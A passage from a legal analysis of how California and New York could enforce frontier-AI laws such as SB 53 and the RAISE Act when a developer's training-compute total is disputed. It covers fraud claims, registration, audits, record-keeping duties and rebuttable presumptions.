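The second statement fits the hypothetical developer that left reinforcement learning out of its count. Even if its chips averaged only 11% utilization in that stage, the true total would be 8.6 × 10^25 operations, about 19% more than it announced. The state could call the announcement misleading without proving that the developer crossed the threshold. The developer would answer that it was describing pretraining, and that no customer would care about the difference between two totals below the threshold. The point about customers is a good one, so the case would probably be weak unless the omitted compute was much larger.

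A false claim about verification or testing is easier to prove than a false compute figure, because the state can prove it by showing that the developer had no contract for the verification or that nobody ran the test. An attorney general who suspects a developer of miscounting should therefore read everything it has published about safety, not just its statements about compute.

New York's attorney general could bring similar claims under section 63(12) of the Executive Law. Courts ask whether a statement has the capacity or tendency to deceive, and the state doesn't have to prove intent. The fraud must be repeated or persistent, but conduct that affects more than one person counts as repeated, so one announcement to thousands of customers could be enough. The state can obtain an injunction, restitution and damages. Section 63(12) has no civil penalty of its own, but New York's consumer-protection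 law allows up to $5,000 per violation for deceptive practices aimed at consumers.

If a developer tells investors that the RAISE Act doesn't apply to it, New York's attorney general could also use the Martin Act, the state's securities fraud law, which doesn't require proof of intent to deceive. Investors have an obvious reason to care whether a company faces penalties and regulation. But if the statement is false only because the developer crossed the threshold, the attorney general would still have to prove the compute.

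The state may have no statement to sue over, because neither act requires a developer to explain why it considers itself exempt, and a cautious lawyer would advise the developer not to. A state can't easily prove fraud from silence when the developer had no duty to speak.

### Claims that still need proof of coverage

California could also plead a missing safety framework as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. The state would still have to prove the compute total, as it would in a suit under SB 53, because the practice is unlawful only if SB 53 covers the developer.

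The claim has advantages besides its longer time limit. The court can order the developer to publish the missing document. District attorneys and some city attorneys can sue under the Unfair Competition Law, as well as the state attorney general. The law's remedies also add to those in other statutes unless a statute expressly says otherwise.

An "unlawful" claim could also reach developers that SB 53's penalty clause misses. Suppose a company with $200 million in revenue trains a frontier model and releases it without a transparency report. It has broken the act, but the act penalizes only large frontier developers. The Unfair Competition Law has no revenue threshold, so the state could ask for an injunction and up to $2,500 per violation. The company would reply that the legislature deliberately spared small developers from penalties. In *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular*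 (1999), the California Supreme Court distinguished between conduct that a statute permits, which is safe from a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, and conduct that it merely doesn't punish, which isn't. The state could cite that distinction, because SB 53 requires the report even from small developers.

The state could instead call a practice "unfair", which doesn't require a violation of another law. California's appeals courts disagree about the test for unfairness in consumer cases. Some weigh the harm against the usefulness of the practice, while others require a connection to a policy in existing law. Under either test, a developer that trained its model with fewer than 10^26 operations could argue that the legislature considered models of that size and chose not to regulate them. The state would have a stronger case if it could identify a specific danger, such as a test environment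 with internet access.

| Claim | What the state must prove | Must it prove more than 10^26 operations? | Main weakness in a compute dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive statement (California or New York) | The statement was likely to deceive | Only if the statement is false because of the threshold | The developer may have said nothing |
| "Unfair" practice (California) | Harm that outweighs its usefulness, or conflict with an existing legal policy | No | Courts disagree about the test |
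| "Unlawful" practice based on SB 53 | The developer is covered and broke the act | Yes | No easier than suing under SB 53 |
| Repeated or persistent illegality based on the RAISE Act | The developer is covered and kept breaking the act | Yes | No easier than suing under the RAISE Act |
| Public nuisance | A substantial and unreasonable interference with a public right | No | A missing document doesn't endanger anyone by itself |

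A state that sues on a claim that doesn't depend on compute might still be able to use discovery to prove the total training compute. In a case about unsafe testing, the size of a training run might be relevant to how capable the model was and what precautions it needed. If the records showed a total above the threshold, the attorney general could ask to add an SB 53 claim. But a judge can refuse discovery requests that have no real connection to the existing claims, so the state shouldn't file a weak nuisance case just to get the scheduler's logs.

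### Registration in New York

New York's regulator, DIGIT, can act without a lawsuit when a large frontier developer fails to file its disclosure statement under section 1428 of the RAISE Act. The New York State Senate's text requires the statement to identify the developer, its addresses, its main owners and three contacts. The statement must also contain "all the information required by the office", so DIGIT could add questions about compute.

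On a useful form, developers would report the total operations for each large model, how they calculated the total, and whether it includes synthetic data, discarded attempts and recomputation. A developer might object that DIGIT can't ask for engineering data because the act lists only names, owners and contacts. DIGIT has the better argument, because its power to require information is in a separate subdivision from the list and would add little if it covered only the listed items.

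DIGIT can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file or for failing to correct false information, and it can also collect any unpaid share of the office's costs. The attorney general could also sue for a larger civil penalty over a false compute figure, arguing that a statement with a false total isn't a "compliant" document.

An attorney general seeking the daily fine would still have to prove the compute figure, because only a company above the threshold has to register. The penalty clause also covers operating a "large frontier model" without a disclosure, but the act defines only "frontier model" and "large frontier developer", so a developer could argue that the phrase is too unclear to support a fine. A court would more likely read the phrase to mean a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer, since the clause refers to the disclosure that "this section" requires.

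Registration could still help the state find suspects. DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed, so anyone can see which large AI companies are missing. The companies that register also have a reason to report those that don't, because registered companies split the office's operating costs. If ten companies should pay equal shares but only five register, each of the five pays twice what it should.

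By early December 2026, DIGIT had focused mostly on getting large developers to register. Governor Kathy Hochul announced in September that registration would begin in November (Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026)). The state has since opened an online portal where large developers must set up access, confirm that the person filing has authority to act for the company, and submit the disclosure information by 1 January 2027. They must also file summaries of the risks from internal use within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, according to the National Law Review, so the summary for the first quarter of 2027 is due by 30 April. The published summaries of these requirements don't mention a compute figure.

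The office is also new. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that the office's first full-time employee was Marc Gilman, whom Hochul appointed deputy director for the RAISE Act in September, and that more staff will follow. A state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would enforce the registration duty, according to The Paypers (2026).

DIGIT could try to close this gap with a rule requiring a compute filing from any company that sells a general-purpose model in New York and earns more than $500 million a year, even if the company thinks the act doesn't cover it. Section 1429, which gives DIGIT its rulemaking power, doesn't expressly limit reporting to frontier developers. A company would object that the legislature had placed duties only on developers above the threshold. It would probably cite *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), in which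 New York's highest court struck down a state agency's smoking restrictions because the agency had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. A rule requiring only a one-page filing to identify covered companies would be more likely to survive than one imposing a full set of duties.

### Rules that would make coverage easier to prove

Legislators could also change the rules so that the state doesn't have to reconstruct a developer's secret compute total. Most of these changes would burden some developers that turn out to be below the threshold.

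Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, imposes duties like those in California and New York and also requires independent audits of safety compliance, according to The Paypers. An auditor could use the developer's own logs to check a compute total without giving the logs to the state. But if only covered developers need an audit, a company that claims to be below the threshold won't hire an auditor. Audits would help more when a developer accepts that one of its models is covered but disputes that another is.

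New York's original RAISE Act required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and to keep their safety protocols for five years, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. The amended act dropped the audits. Audits would require developers to pay fees and commit staff time, and would give outsiders access to some of the developers' most valuable secrets.

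If a developer doesn't notify the European Commission that a model has reached 10^25 operations, the Commission can still designate the model as having systemic risk once it learns of it. It can also designate a model below that threshold, based on factors such as the number of parameters, benchmark results and number of users. The Commission can demand information and fine a developer for giving false answers.

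A designation power would let a state regulate a capable model even if nobody could establish its compute total. But developers would find it harder to know in advance which duties applied to them, and a regulator could treat similar companies differently. The EU limits these problems by letting developers argue that a model above the threshold doesn't pose systemic risk, and ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months. A state would need a similar process and experts to run it.

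A state could require companies to keep job logs, token counts and utilization data for several years. Engineers already produce most of these records, and storing them would cost little. Hourly utilization averages for 50,000 chips over 30 days would take up less than a gigabyte at 16 bytes per reading. Securing the records and making sure they were complete and accurate would cost more.

The duty to keep records would have to apply to companies that haven't admitted crossing the threshold. A legislature could base it on revenue and the sale of a general-purpose model, or set a lower compute threshold, such as 10^25 operations. The state would still have to prove that a developer crossed the lower threshold, but a developer near 10^26 would struggle to argue that it was below 10^25. Compulsory records would also strengthen the comparison with *Mt. Clemens*, the case about unrecorded working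 hours, because developers could no longer argue that they had no duty to record their training compute.

Developers might challenge compulsory disclosure as unconstitutional. xAI has sued California over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Sokhansanj writes in a commentary on the case that xAI claims the law forces it to reveal trade secrets and compels its speech. He adds that developers could use the same arguments against other AI transparency laws. A federal district court refused to block AB 2013 while the case continued, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit (IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*). A duty to keep records, or to file a total confidentially, should be easier to defend than a duty to publish one, because competitors wouldn't see the information.

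A legislature could create a **rebuttable presumption**, under which courts would presume that a developer crossed the threshold once the state proved certain simpler facts, unless the developer showed otherwise. For example, the presumption could apply when a company sold a general-purpose model and used at least 70 million H100-hours for training in one year, which is enough for 10^26 operations at 40% utilization. The hypothetical developer used 108 million GPU-hours, so it would have to produce evidence that it stayed below the threshold. It would win if it used its token logs to show the lower total of 8.6 × 10^25 operations, but it would probably lose if it had deleted them.

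The trigger has to be high enough to exclude most smaller developers. If the legislature set it at 28 million H100-hours, the minimum for 10^26 operations at full 16-bit speed, the trigger would also cover a developer that averaged 25% utilization and performed only 2.5 × 10^25 operations. The trigger should also measure computing capacity rather than chip-hours, because newer chips perform more operations in an hour.

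A presumption can shift more or less of the burden to the developer. California's Evidence Code distinguishes between a presumption that disappears once the other side offers contrary evidence and one that makes the other side disprove the presumed fact. The first, weaker form would be fairer to a small company with incomplete records, and would still force a developer with good logs to produce them. DIGIT couldn't adopt the stronger form by rule for its own hearings, because New York's administrative procedure law puts the burden of proof on whoever starts the proceeding unless a statute provides otherwise.

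| Rule | How it would help the state | What it would leave unsolved | Main cost to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Someone outside the company checks the total | Companies that deny coverage may never hire an auditor | Fees and access to secrets |
| Notification and designation | A regulator can act without waiting for the developer to admit coverage | The regulator still needs reliable information | Less certainty about who is covered |
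| Compulsory records | The evidence exists when the state asks for it | The state still has to obtain and interpret it | Secure storage and accurate accounting |
| Rebuttable presumption | The developer has to answer evidence about its chips | The state still has to prove the chip use | Some companies below the threshold must prove it |

Compulsory records and a weak presumption would probably solve more of the problem than audits or designation, and the first two work best together. The state might still have to fight for the logs in court if the law only required developers to keep them. If the law created a presumption without requiring records, an honest developer might lose because it had routinely deleted data it had no duty to keep.
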